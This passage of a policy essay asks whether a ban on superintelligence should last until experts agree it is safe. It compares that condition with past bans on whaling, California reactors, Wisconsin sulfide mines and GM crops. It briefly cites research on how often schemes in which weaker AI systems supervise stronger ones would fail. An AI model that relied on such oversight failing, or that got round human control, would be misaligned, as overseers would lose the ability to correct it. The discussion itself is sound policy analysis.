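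The reactor is his best example, because the safety case comes before construction, but it only partly answers Ball. Engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they have tested the pumps and fuel and have run earlier reactors. Ball made a similar point about aircraft, where the regulator asks for evidence that the turbines and other parts meet technical standards, not for proof that the plane won't crash. An AI developer could test methods of control on weaker systems, if the ban allows those, but nobody yet knows which results would still hold for a system smarter than its testers.

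Some research on controlling a superintelligence can be done without having one. Tegmark and three MIT students calculated how often a popular proposal, in which AI systems help supervise more capable ones, would fail. In their most optimistic scenario, it failed 92% of the time. A calculation like this can expose a bad plan with fairly little effort, but it is much harder to use one to convince a sceptic that a good plan will work. Research that can continue under a ban may therefore be better at producing reasons to keep the ban than reasons to lift it.

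The ban can also make open-minded experts behave like committed ones. An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 90% would need evidence about 900 times more likely if the technology is safe than if it is dangerous to lower her estimate to 1%. If the law forbids every experiment that could produce such evidence, she will vote "unsafe" at every review, even though that evidence would have changed her mind. Ball is right that this is a serious problem, and it gets worse as the ban covers more precursor systems.

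Ball's other main worry was that the many established businesses and professions threatened by AI would use a licensing body "as a cudgel" against useful technology. He imagined a panel that included union representatives being asked whether a new model might eliminate jobs or do some other vague harm, and voting to block a system that would benefit most people. If the Supreme Court were asked only whether the same model would take over the world, he expected a vote of 0–9 and wouldn't be very concerned about the outcome. Ball gave no example of an AI regulator being misused in this way, but Stigler's theory predicts the behaviour, and Tegmark said he "totally" agreed that the danger was real. Tegmark would be happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

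Ball and Tegmark were closer than their opening statements suggested. Both preferred a narrow question, which leaves a threatened industry less to exploit. They still disagreed about timing. Ball wanted standards to grow out of experience and lawsuits, though he admitted that lawsuits are no help if everyone is dead. Tegmark accepted learning from mistakes for cars, but not for a technology where one mistake could leave nobody to learn from it.

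Ball fairly remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. Regulators approve medicines, aircraft and reactors, usually with expert advice, and don't have to wait for a whole scientific field to agree. Tegmark's precedents support an approving authority like the one Anthony Aguirre proposed much better than they support a consensus condition.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts an earlier exchange in which Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever". The "until proven safe" part concerned him because he couldn't see how existing research could go on. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed its drafters meant the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

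Ball's reaction makes more sense than it first seems, because a ban that lasts until somebody demonstrates safety may need an exempt builder, whom a government must then choose, while a permanent ban needs no one to build the forbidden system. But this is an objection to one way of running the ban, and a permanent ban with the same scope would stop at least as much research. "Proven safe" is also Ball's phrase, and it is stricter than the statement's wording. Mowshowitz, who also signed the statement, doesn't think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

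### Telling obstruction from useful dissent

A reviewer who could recognize manufactured doubt could simply leave it out of the count. Motives are a poor guide, as the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*. Good scientists also want particular results, along with fame and money, and outsiders can rarely tell what drives someone. Biddle and Leuschner look at the research instead. They hold that dissent from a hypothesis damages science if four things are all true:

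1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles oestrogen, show how the choice of test animal can help keep scientists from agreeing. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Toxicologists' standards call for animals that respond to the kind of substance under test, so a reviewer could fault the choice without knowing the reason for it.

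Bad dissent also takes up researchers' time. In 2005 the US congressman Joe Barton cited a newspaper article about flawed criticisms of the climate scientist Michael Mann and demanded that Mann disclose his funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann called responding a "major time sink" and had to hire lawyers.

These criteria fit a company defending a product already on sale, but not an opponent who exaggerates the danger of a banned product, because that opponent is willing to impose risks on producers. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann raised a version of this objection in *The Fight against Doubt* (2018). As Miller summarizes it, people who deny that childhood vaccines are safe, or that HIV causes AIDS, work against the financial interests of drug companies, yet their views are among the clearest cases of harmful dissent. Biddle and Leuschner offered their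 conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so these examples don't refute them. But the conditions give someone reviewing a ban no test for the kind of obstruction she is most likely to meet.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that any test for harmful dissent can work. According to Katherine Furman's review of their book *The Fight against Doubt*, they conclude that every criterion would also exclude some useful science. A rule against financial interests would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. Scientists also disagree about whether someone has broken a methodological rule, since they differ over what is signal and what is noise. In an earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they called targeting dissent "misguided and dangerous". They would rather build trust in mainstream science so that bad dissent has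 less effect. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki turned to fringe scientists on AIDS because he suspected the mainstream of racism, and 330,000 people died avoidably as a result. But building trust is slow, and a review panel can't wait for it before deciding whose views to count.

Two later proposals apply to dissent from either side. The test in *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017) is whether someone has produced skewed science and spread it effectively, regardless of motives or stakes. Miller would reject dissent from people who knowingly set a standard of evidence that makes one result almost unreachable. A panel could apply his rule by asking each objector, before a study begins, which result would change her mind.

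Some obstructers would fail that test, but so would some honest people. Suppose an expert says that only experiments on a working superintelligence could convince her it is safe. Nobody can run those experiments under a ban, so she could never judge it safe while the ban lasts. But she may be right that no weaker evidence would be enough. Excluding her would make it easier to lift the ban on an unsafe system, which for superintelligence is probably a far worse mistake than keeping the ban too long.

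## Whaling, reactors and mines: three bans that named what would end them

Governments have written exit conditions into bans before. Three of those bans lasted for decades: the international moratorium on commercial whaling, California's ban on new nuclear reactors, and Wisconsin's ban on mines in sulfide rock. None ended because somebody met its condition. The first two are still in force, and Wisconsin's legislature repealed the third.

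| | Commercial whaling | Reactors in California | Sulfide mines in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1982, with effect from the 1985/86 season | 1976 | 1998 |
| What had to happen | A scientific assessment by 1990, after which governments would "consider" new catch limits | A finding that an approved, demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste exists | Proof of ten years' mining, and ten years' closure, without pollution |
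| Who decides | Member governments, by a three-quarters vote | The state energy commission, subject to the legislature | The state's Department of Natural Resources |
| Position in late 2026 | In force | In force | Repealed from July 2018 |

Most of the people who have written about these cases also took part in the disputes. Those who wanted the bans lifted tend to say that opponents obstructed the process, and those who wanted to keep them say the condition was never met. The real objection may also have had nothing to do with the evidence the law required, in which case meeting the condition would have changed few minds. All three explanations can be partly true of the same ban.

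### Whaling: the scientists agreed and the ban stayed

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which member governments regulate whaling, voted for the moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. The clause sets commercial catch limits at zero. It also provides for a review "based upon the best scientific advice", and it gave the commission until 1990 to assess the effect on whale stocks and consider other limits. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, argues from this text that the ban was temporary. He is right that the text doesn't make the ban permanent, but it only requires the commission to consider new limits, not to set them. Any change needs three-quarters of the votes; otherwise the limit stays at zero.

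Joji Morishita was a Japanese government scientist and later chaired the International Whaling Commission, so his account gives Japan's side. The debates he quotes only partly support it. In 1981 the British delegation said it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". But it also wanted whalers to have satisfactory killing methods, a condition that whale counts could not satisfy and that the 1982 clause left out. The commission lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the reasons for the vote, alongside scientific uncertainty.

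According to Goodman (2017), in *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee*, the commission's scientists agreed by consensus in the early 1970s that science could not justify a blanket ban, and in 1982 they did not advise that conservation required one. Goodman, who has served on Japan's delegation since 1998, also thinks the scientific committee has become politicized.

After the vote, the committee spent about eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales people can safely catch from a given stock. It uses past catches and population surveys, and its designers tested it in computer simulations in which the data were wrong or an environmental disaster cut the population. The method is very cautious. Doug Butterworth, a fisheries scientist on the committee, said that almost every fishery in the world would have to close if governments applied it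 to fish. It would still allow some catches from abundant stocks such as minke whales.

The committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure in 1993, but the commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned. In his letter, which Morishita reprints, he wrote that the reasons for the refusal were "nothing to do with science" and that some governments had quoted the committee's report out of context to make those reasons look scientific. Hammond's account is more credible than Japan's because he came from a country that opposed whaling and had nothing obvious to gain. His complaint also describes manufactured doubt, because those governments used selective quotation to suggest a disagreement that the committee did not have.

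The commission endorsed the procedure in 1994 but didn't put it into use. It first wanted an inspection scheme to make sure that whalers kept to their limits. This was reasonable, because even a careful catch limit is no use if whalers misreport their catches. Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed over 100,000 more whales than they reported.

Governments negotiated over the scheme from 1994 to 2006. They disagreed about how many foreign observers to put on ships, how to track those ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. Morishita counts more than 40 meetings and claims that whenever the whaling countries accepted one condition, their opponents proposed another. He also reports that those opponents blamed the whaling countries for resisting international observers and refusing to bear the costs.

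The commission's own chronology offers a clue about who was stalling, though it doesn't settle the question. In 2004 the chair proposed a compromise under which whaling would restart only in national waters for an initial period, such as five years, with inspectors or observers on board wherever practical. Several governments called the safeguards inadequate. Another objection was to linking the scheme's adoption to lifting the moratorium, which extra observers could not have resolved. In 2005 Japan put forward a scheme that would have ended the moratorium. It received 23 votes in favour and 29 against, and needed 39 in favour to pass. A year later the working group reported an impasse.

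Two other decisions suggest that many governments opposed whaling even if the stocks could bear it. In 1994, the year it endorsed the procedure, the commission created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean, where it banned commercial whaling "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales. In 1997 it told its scientists not to apply the procedure to minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere unless instructed to, and Goodman reported 20 years later that the instruction still stood. The commission's website put the Antarctic minke population at several hundred thousand. The 1997 instruction may have an innocent explanation, since the scientists had little reason to calculate catch limits for whales in a sanctuary. But it prevented the commission's experts from producing the finding most likely to favour whaling.

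### From Florianópolis to Hobart

The International Whaling Commission declared in *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), adopted that September in Florianópolis, Brazil, that its role includes restoring whale populations to "pre-industrial levels" and that keeping the moratorium is important to that end. This is a much higher standard than the one in the 1982 clause, which concerned only what the science implied for catch limits. Like all the commission's resolutions, this one isn't binding.

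The vote was 40 to 27 with four abstentions, according to *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a neutral reporting service. The majority was 60% of the votes cast for or against, enough to pass a resolution but well short of the three-quarters needed to impose a moratorium. Neither side could have won a binding vote in 2018, so the ban stayed because it was the default. If the 1982 clause had been written to expire in 1990 unless renewed, the whaling countries would have needed only a quarter of the votes to end the ban. The clause's deadline for reviewing the ban did not give them that advantage, because missing it had no consequence.

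The same meeting rejected a Japanese proposal to let whaling and conservation coexist, and in December Japan announced that it would leave. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, though it was legally required to do so by 1990. The Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), a Japanese campaign group, didn't believe this was the real reason and pointed to the costs of Japan's research whaling, which the government had used to keep hunting under a scientific exemption. Japan hadn't always sought compromise. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024), Japan said at a 2010 meeting about a truce that the main obstacle was the demand that it stop whaling in the Antarctic. It still stopped Antarctic whaling when it left the commission in 2019.

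Japan now hunts minke, Bryde's and sei whales in its own waters. In its *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), the Government of Japan promised to set catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure, which the commission itself has never used. Norway and Iceland hunt under formal objections to the moratorium. Campaigners dispute how careful any of the three countries are. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* describes a 2024 resolution against catches "less conservative" than those the commission accepts as sustainable. The resolution, which also backed the moratorium, passed by 37 votes to 12, or just over three-quarters. Japan no longer had a vote, so its departure had strengthened the majority it was protesting against. The resignation of worried staff would strengthen the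 optimists at an AI company in the same way.

The commission most recently met in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but its supporters withdrew it on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*, by the campaign group OceanCare, counts it as the country's third attempt in four years. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially. Asked in 2024 about a possible bargain with Japan, its commissioner replied, "Is that wrong?" after pointing to more than $200 million of Japanese aid over two decades.

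Goodman makes a matching accusation against anti-whaling countries, that they recruited new members from the late 1970s to reach a three-quarters majority. Any country can join by signing up, so either side could add voters. Neither accusation proves that anyone bought a vote, but the incentive was the one that Stigler's theory predicts. The scientists gave a unanimous answer, but governments did the voting, so it made more sense to recruit governments.

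Hammond had no reason to invent the obstruction, and it explains much of what happened after 1992. But the condition was also partly unmet, because the inspection scheme doesn't exist and, as the chair noted in a 2004 paper, the scientists could give advice on catch limits for very few species and areas. Applying the procedure faithfully would still have left most of the ban in place. For those few abundant stocks, the moratorium looks like false retention if "safe" means only that the population can sustain the catch.

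Many opponents reject that meaning. The Animal Welfare Institute's *2018* (2018), a statement to the Florianópolis meeting, calls all whaling "inherently cruel". In 2022 the institute urged governments not even to reopen talks on inspection. This is a respectable moral position, and better surveys of minke whales would not change it. Governments worried about whale numbers and governments that disliked whaling itself both supported the 1982 clause, but it stated only the first concern. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are just as divided in their reasons.

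### California: waiting for Washington to bury the waste

California's condition is much more exact. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2*, bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for permanently disposing of high-level waste, and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission can make this finding before any disposal site is open.

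The commission must then report its finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days. During that time, either house can reject the finding by a majority vote, but it must give reasons and, as far as possible, guidance on how to fix the problem. The commission then reconsiders, and if it repeats the finding, only a statute passed by both houses can stop it. This gives politicians a check on the experts but makes it harder for them to refuse forever without saying why. The law doesn't require regular reviews, though, and according to an analysis for the California Legislature, the commission has no recent evaluation of its own.

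Neither the commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever made the finding, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. The legislature has therefore not yet used its power to reject one.

Federal law partly shaped the reason California gave for its ban. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, while states decide whether they need a power plant and whether it makes economic sense. A state ban based on safety would therefore have been invalid. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a utility that had hoped to build several plants along the coast, challenged the ban, but in 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld it because the state had defended it on economic grounds. California argued that if there was nowhere to send spent fuel, storage could fill up, and a plant might have to shut down or face unpredictable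 costs.

The justices accepted this explanation and declined to search for the legislature's true motive. They also noted that Congress could overrule the state if it thought such bans were holding nuclear power back. The ruling makes the motives of 1976 very hard to reconstruct, because a lawmaker who feared radiation had good reason to talk about costs. Voters were about to decide on Proposition 15, a tougher anti-nuclear measure, when the legislature passed the ban, and some members probably wanted a milder law to help defeat it. Proposition 15 lost by about two to one.

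California's condition, as worded, is still unmet. The United States has no permanent repository for commercial spent fuel, which remains at the reactor sites. An existing federal facility takes defence waste but not fuel from power plants. Anyone who wanted to lift the ban without changing the law would therefore have to interpret "demonstrated" very loosely.

Opponents did help keep California's condition unmet, but mostly outside the state. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987. Nevada fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff still completed their safety review and concluded by early 2015 that the design would meet the radiation limits after closure. They didn't recommend authorizing construction, partly because the government lacked the necessary land and water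 rights. If the federal regulator had licensed the site, California's commission would have had a decent basis for finding that the condition was met. When a ban's exit condition depends on another government's decision, people who may never have thought about the ban can keep it in place.

Permanent disposal may also be the wrong test, since it seems stricter than near-term safety requires. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) cites the federal regulator's view that the storage casks at one closed plant are safe for at least 60 years beyond their licence. A reactor could therefore run for its whole life without its fuel becoming an immediate danger. This doesn't meet the condition, because someone still has to deal with the fuel afterwards.

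### The 2026 repeal bills

Attempts to change the law have mostly tried to get around the waste test rather than show that it has been met. AB 305, a bill to amend the ban, died in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305*. In April an Assembly committee rejected AB 1757, which would have opened the state to small modular reactors. The most ambitious proposal, AB 2647, would have exempted designs that federal regulators had licensed since 2005. Lisa Calderon, the Democrat who wrote it, argued that California needed to consider nuclear power to reach its clean-electricity goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). The article also reports that AI is increasing demand for electricity.

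Calderon removed the exemption before the committee voted, leaving a bill that only orders a study, so the ban hasn't changed. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026). By July 2027 the energy commission must assess what advanced nuclear technology could do for the state and whether new plants could help it cheaply reach 100% clean electricity by 2045, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026).

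*Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that lawmakers now worry much more about their climate targets than about spent fuel. In terms of the earlier formula, they have raised their estimate of *R*, the loss from keeping the ban, while the evidence on waste has not changed. That is a legitimate reason to repeal the law, but it does not justify the energy commission declaring the condition met, because the condition is only about waste.

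Opponents have more than one objection too. Haakon Williams, who runs the anti-nuclear Committee to Bridge the Gap, said in April that the moratorium "has always been contingent" on safe disposal, according to Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*. He also called it reckless to lift the ban while the federal government weakens reactor safety rules, according to Christie's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, an article for the Sierra Club, a large environmental group that fought the bills. Christie adds that small reactors would be expensive and that California will probably not need them.

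If a repository opened tomorrow, these groups would very likely still oppose new reactors. Their argument about waste can still be sincere, since people can have several good reasons for the same view. Unlike in the whaling case, their other reasons have not been needed to keep the ban in place. Nobody has yet presented California with the evidence its law requires, so "truly unmet" is the best explanation of why the ban remains.

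### Wisconsin: one clean mine or two

Many metal ores contain sulfides, which form sulfuric acid when mining exposes them to air and water. The acid can wash heavy metals into streams and groundwater for a very long time. In the 1990s a company planned to mine a large zinc and copper deposit near Crandon in northern Wisconsin, upstream of the Wolf River and close to the wild rice beds of the Sokaogon Ojibwe. A coalition of tribes, anglers and environmental groups fought the plan and won a state law in 1998 that its supporters called "Prove It First".

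The law barred the Department of Natural Resources from permitting a sulfide mine until the department had made two findings, based on information that the applicant supplied and the department verified. The first was that "a mining operation" in acid-generating sulfide rock, somewhere in the United States or Canada, had run for at least ten years without polluting water through acid drainage or heavy metals. The second was that "a mining operation" of the same type had been closed for at least ten years without such pollution.

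Environmental groups commonly described this as a demand for one mine that had done both. The wording doesn't require that, and a company could plausibly offer a different mine for each finding. If a single mine has to pass, the evidence takes at least 20 years to produce, and the mine's technology will be at least that old. With two mines, a company could pair a working mine that has not leaked yet with a closed one that was too small or short-lived to do much harm.

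The company behind the Crandon project offered three examples, in California, Arizona and northern Canada. The department never issued a final determination that any of them qualified. In 2003 two tribes that opposed the mine, the Sokaogon and the Forest County Potawatomi, bought the project for $16.5 million and ended it. That left the department with no application to rule on and no losing applicant who might appeal and have a court interpret the law, so the dispute over one mine or two stayed open.

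Both sides argued most about a mine in Wisconsin itself, the Flambeau mine near Ladysmith. It produced copper and gold from 1993 to 1997, and its owner then filled in the pit and replanted the site. Because it had run for only about four years, it could never satisfy the first finding. It could be relevant to the second only if the law allowed a different mine for each finding. It was also an easy case, because the company shipped its ore elsewhere for processing and so left no pond of processing waste.

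Even whether Flambeau had polluted anything depended on a definition. Under the 1998 law, pollution meant damage that broke an environmental law "as determined by" a legal proceeding. Monitoring found raised levels of copper in a small stream beside the site. Environmental groups sued, and in 2012 a federal judge ruled that the company had discharged pollutants without the permit that the Clean Water Act requires. The copper in the stream had not changed when an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2013 because the state had told the company that its mining permit was enough. A definition like this is open to gaming, since a company can keep a clean record by settling on the right terms or by having a lenient regulator. The drafters anticipated some of this and counted agreed penalties and orders for corrective action as violations.

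Wisconsin's legislature ended the argument by repealing the condition. Governor Scott Walker signed the repeal in December 2017, and it took effect on 1 July 2018. Supporters, led by state senator Tom Tiffany, cited Flambeau as proof that companies could mine sulfide ore safely. They didn't need the department to agree, because the repeal required no finding about any mine. Companies still have to apply for a permit, but they no longer have to give an example of a safe mine.

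The record here supports a mixture of explanations, but more weakly than in the other two cases. The regulator never made either finding, so the condition was formally unmet, but that is not evidence that no mine would have passed. Opponents obstructed the Crandon project openly, with lawsuits and finally with money, and there is no sign that they stopped the department from assessing the three examples. Many of them also had objections that a mine's good record in Arizona could not have resolved. The Sokaogon wanted to protect a particular lake and the rice in it, and a good record elsewhere would have been little evidence that these would be safe.

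Wisconsin's law did at least let mines in other places supply the evidence, which a worldwide ban on superintelligence could not do.

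## GM crops and nuclear power after the safety assessments

Expert bodies have largely agreed, despite gaps in their evidence, that the genetically modified (GM) foods on sale are no riskier than ordinary ones and that nuclear power kills far fewer people than coal or gas. Many countries still restrict GM crops, nuclear power or both, but hardly any of these restrictions were supposed to end when experts agreed. This weakens any argument by critics of consensus conditions that the restrictions prove governments ignore safety findings they dislike.

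### What the GM crop reviews tested

The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) summarized 50 projects that had cost about €200 million. Its main conclusion, based on these and earlier projects (more than 130 in total, by over 500 research groups), was that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than the products of conventional plant breeding.

That conclusion is about the technique, and much of the money funded work other than testing food. Three of the ten food-safety projects developed ways to detect GM ingredients. *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues, 2015) found only five published animal feeding studies in the part of the review about testing GM food. None of the five used a food already on the market or lasted longer than 90 days. The review is decent evidence that genetic modification creates no special category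 of danger, but it provides little evidence about any particular product.

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, looked at the products themselves. Its 20-member committee heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public submissions. It found no differences that pointed to a higher health risk from the GM foods on sale than from their non-GM counterparts. But it refused to generalize about GM crops as a whole, because almost all the evidence concerned resistance to herbicides and insects in maize, soybean and cotton.

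The committee had no long-term studies comparing the diets of sick and healthy people, so it compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly haven't. Rates of cancer, autism and coeliac disease changed in similar ways in both regions. This comparison would probably reveal a large effect, but if GM food raised the rate of a common cancer by 1%, differences in smoking and screening would easily hide it.

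The animal tests have a similar weakness. The National Academies calculated that in one typical rat study, GM food would have had to raise the white blood cell count by about 35% for researchers to be fairly sure of detecting the change. In another study, scientists fed rats rice engineered to contain a toxic bean protein and found no meaningful harm after 90 days. Either the protein was harmless in that form or the test couldn't detect the harm it did. Farm records are more reassuring, since American livestock stayed as healthy as before when their feed changed from non-GM to mostly GM. But farmers slaughter most of these animals young, so the records can't rule out diseases of old age.

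### The Séralini rats

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues reported tumours and early deaths in rats that had eaten a GM maize called NK603, or drunk water containing the weedkiller Roundup, for two years. They used 200 Sprague-Dawley rats in groups of ten, with nine treated groups and one control group for each sex.

Sprague-Dawley rats often develop tumours as they age, whatever they eat. Suppose 70% would do so on any diet. Even if the treatments are harmless, there is then a 77% chance that at least one of nine treated groups of ten has nine or more rats with tumours. There is also a 15% chance that no more than five of the ten control rats develop tumours, which would make most of the treated groups look worse. Groups of ten are therefore too small to separate a treatment's effect on tumour rates from chance.

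The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that the Séralini team's GMO rat paper did not meet acceptable scientific standards, according to Chemistry World's *Journal retracts paper for ‘inconclusive’ results*. *Food and Chemical Toxicology* retracted the paper in November 2013. The publisher, Elsevier, found no fraud and called the results "inconclusive" but "not incorrect" (*Elsevier Announces Article Retraction from Journal Food and Chemical Toxicology*). In a statement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013), Séralini's team replied that it had already answered the criticisms about the strain and number of rats.

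The study was poor, but the retraction was also odd. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle cited publishing guidelines on when editors should consider retraction and asked why peer review had not stopped the paper. Many published studies are inconclusive, and journals rarely retract them for that reason. Court documents released in 2017 showed that the journal's editor, A. Wallace Hayes, had made a consulting agreement in 2012 with Monsanto, the maker of NK603 and Roundup. Hayes told the New York Times that he was not under contract at the time of the retraction and that Monsanto had no part in the decision. The paper's defenders would have had much less to object to if the journal had given a stronger reason for the retraction or if its editor had had no such tie.

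Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study in 2014. According to *The Definition of Scientific Consensus and the Shifting Debate on GMO Safety* (Shelomi, 2026), the journal did this without further peer review of the science.

The European Union paid for a better test, a project called G-TwYST that fed NK603 maize to rats in three trials from 2014 to 2018. One trial lasted two years and used 50 animals of each sex per group. The project found no treatment-related effects, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. Testbiotech, a German group that is usually critical of GM crops, accepted in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603* (2018) that the rats showed no clear signs of harm, but noted that the rat strain and study design differed from Séralini's.

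The campaign group GMWatch did not accept the result. In *Male rats fed GM maize sprayed with Roundup died prematurely* (2019), it cited a sentence in the published paper reporting significantly higher mortality in one group of treated males, and accused the researchers of burying it. The researchers should have mentioned this finding in the abstract. But a trial with so many comparisons will usually produce a few false positives, so one such difference is weak evidence of harm.

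These two reactions help answer Shelomi's charge that probably no amount of evidence would make Séralini's scientific defenders accept any GM crop as safe. If so, they would be committed experts. Testbiotech's response shows that at least some critics are responsive.

### Did scientists agree?

Hilbeck and colleagues' article began as a public statement in 2013, which more than 300 people had signed by that December. The article argues that the evidence on the safety of GM crops is too thin and contradictory to support a claim of consensus either way, but it doesn't assert that the crops are dangerous.

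Some of the statement's arguments are weak. It treats case-by-case assessment of GM crops by more than 160 governments as a sign that scientists disagree. Regulators also assess new medicines case by case, and this isn't taken as evidence of disagreement about established drugs such as aspirin. Shelomi makes the related objection that the consensus rests on the results of the individual GM crop tests. The statement also cites Séralini's republished study as disturbing evidence without mentioning the study's faults. Lawyers and social scientists could sign the statement, so its list of signatories has some of the problems of the climate petition described earlier.

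The best available count is a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, in which 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Most people would call 88% a broad consensus, but a law with a 90% threshold would have kept GM food off the market. If the law had also required strong public support, GM food would have missed that condition by a wide margin. The members surveyed came from every field of science, so a poll of toxicologists might have given a different figure.

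Shelomi defines consensus as agreement in the research, not in a poll of researchers, so he would reject this way of deciding. His definition excludes petitions, but somebody still has to decide which research is good enough to count.

The critics have a stronger case about who did the research. Hilbeck and colleagues cite a review in which most of the studies that found GM food as safe as other food came from biotechnology companies or their associates. They also cite a survey of 62 life scientists on the environmental risks. Scientists with industry funding or training in molecular biology tended to be favourable, while ecologists and publicly funded scientists were more cautious. Training and funding overlap, so the survey can't show that money changed anyone's view. In 2011, Johan Diels and colleagues analysed 94 health studies and found that those with an author employed by industry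 were much more likely to favour the product, but the source of the funding made no clear difference.

Companies could also decide who studied their seeds. Farmers who buy GM seed sign an agreement restricting its use, and those agreements commonly barred research without permission. In 2009, 26 American specialists in maize insects told the Environmental Protection Agency that these restrictions made independent research on many critical questions legally impossible. They withheld their names because they feared companies would cut off their access. Their complaint is hard to dismiss because most of them worked with the technology and were not campaigning against it. Seed companies later loosened the terms for agricultural research at many public universities.

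The campaign group Food & Water Watch accused the National Academies of taking biotechnology money and using "pro-GMO scientists", according to HealthDay's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016). The listed funders of the Academies' report were charities, the US Department of Agriculture and the Academies themselves. But in 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab found that six of the 20 committee members had financial ties, such as patents or company research grants, that the report did not disclose. The Academies disputed that these ties broke their rules.

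None of this makes the main finding likely to be wrong. The livestock records and disease statistics did not come from seed companies, and G-TwYST was publicly funded. But governments deserve criticism for relying on companies' own tests for years and paying for a good independent one only after a bad study had frightened people.

### How the restrictions on GM crops began and ended

The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004. The moratorium was informal and held because enough governments refused to approve anything. In June 1999 five of them (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) said they would end it once the EU had new rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU passed such rules in 2003, and approvals resumed the following year.

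The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. It also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had approved, because those states had not based the bans on a proper risk assessment. The panel said it was not deciding whether GM crops were safe.

Those national bans relied on a clause in EU law that let a country suspend a crop if new information suggested a risk. EU scientists examined the countries' evidence and found nothing that changed their assessment, but as with whaling, they only advised the governments that made the decision. In 2005 the Commission proposed lifting eight of the bans, and ministers from the member states voted to keep them all.

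In 2015 a new EU directive let governments ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, provided the reasons did not conflict with the EU's own assessment of environmental risk. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out that year. Before the directive, a government that disliked GM farming for these other reasons had to claim that it was dangerous, which gave it a motive to seek out alarming studies.

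Kenya's ban came closest to a consensus condition. In November 2012, two months after Séralini's paper appeared, the Kenyan cabinet banned imports of GM food until there was enough information to show that it did not endanger public health. The cabinet did not specify who would judge this or how. The ban outlasted both the journal's retraction of the paper a year later and the G-TwYST results. A new government lifted it in October 2022, during the worst drought in 40 years, citing expert bodies' opinions that had been available for most of the decade. Opponents went to court, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended GM imports again while it considered their case.

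Golden Rice, engineered to supply vitamin A, faced a similar demand in the Philippines. Regulators approved it for food in 2019 and for planting in 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit, applying the precautionary principle, which favours caution when possible harm is serious and the science uncertain. The order lasts until government agencies submit proof of safety and legal compliance. A few credible-looking objections were enough to stop the crop because the judges only had to decide whether doubt existed, not how many experts shared it.

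### The EU's 2026 law on gene editing

A new European law loosens the rules for some newer techniques. Regulation 2026/1388, which Parliament and the member states adopted on 17 June 2026, covers plants made by editing their own genes or by adding genes from plants they could breed with. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but won't apply until 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover these plants until then.

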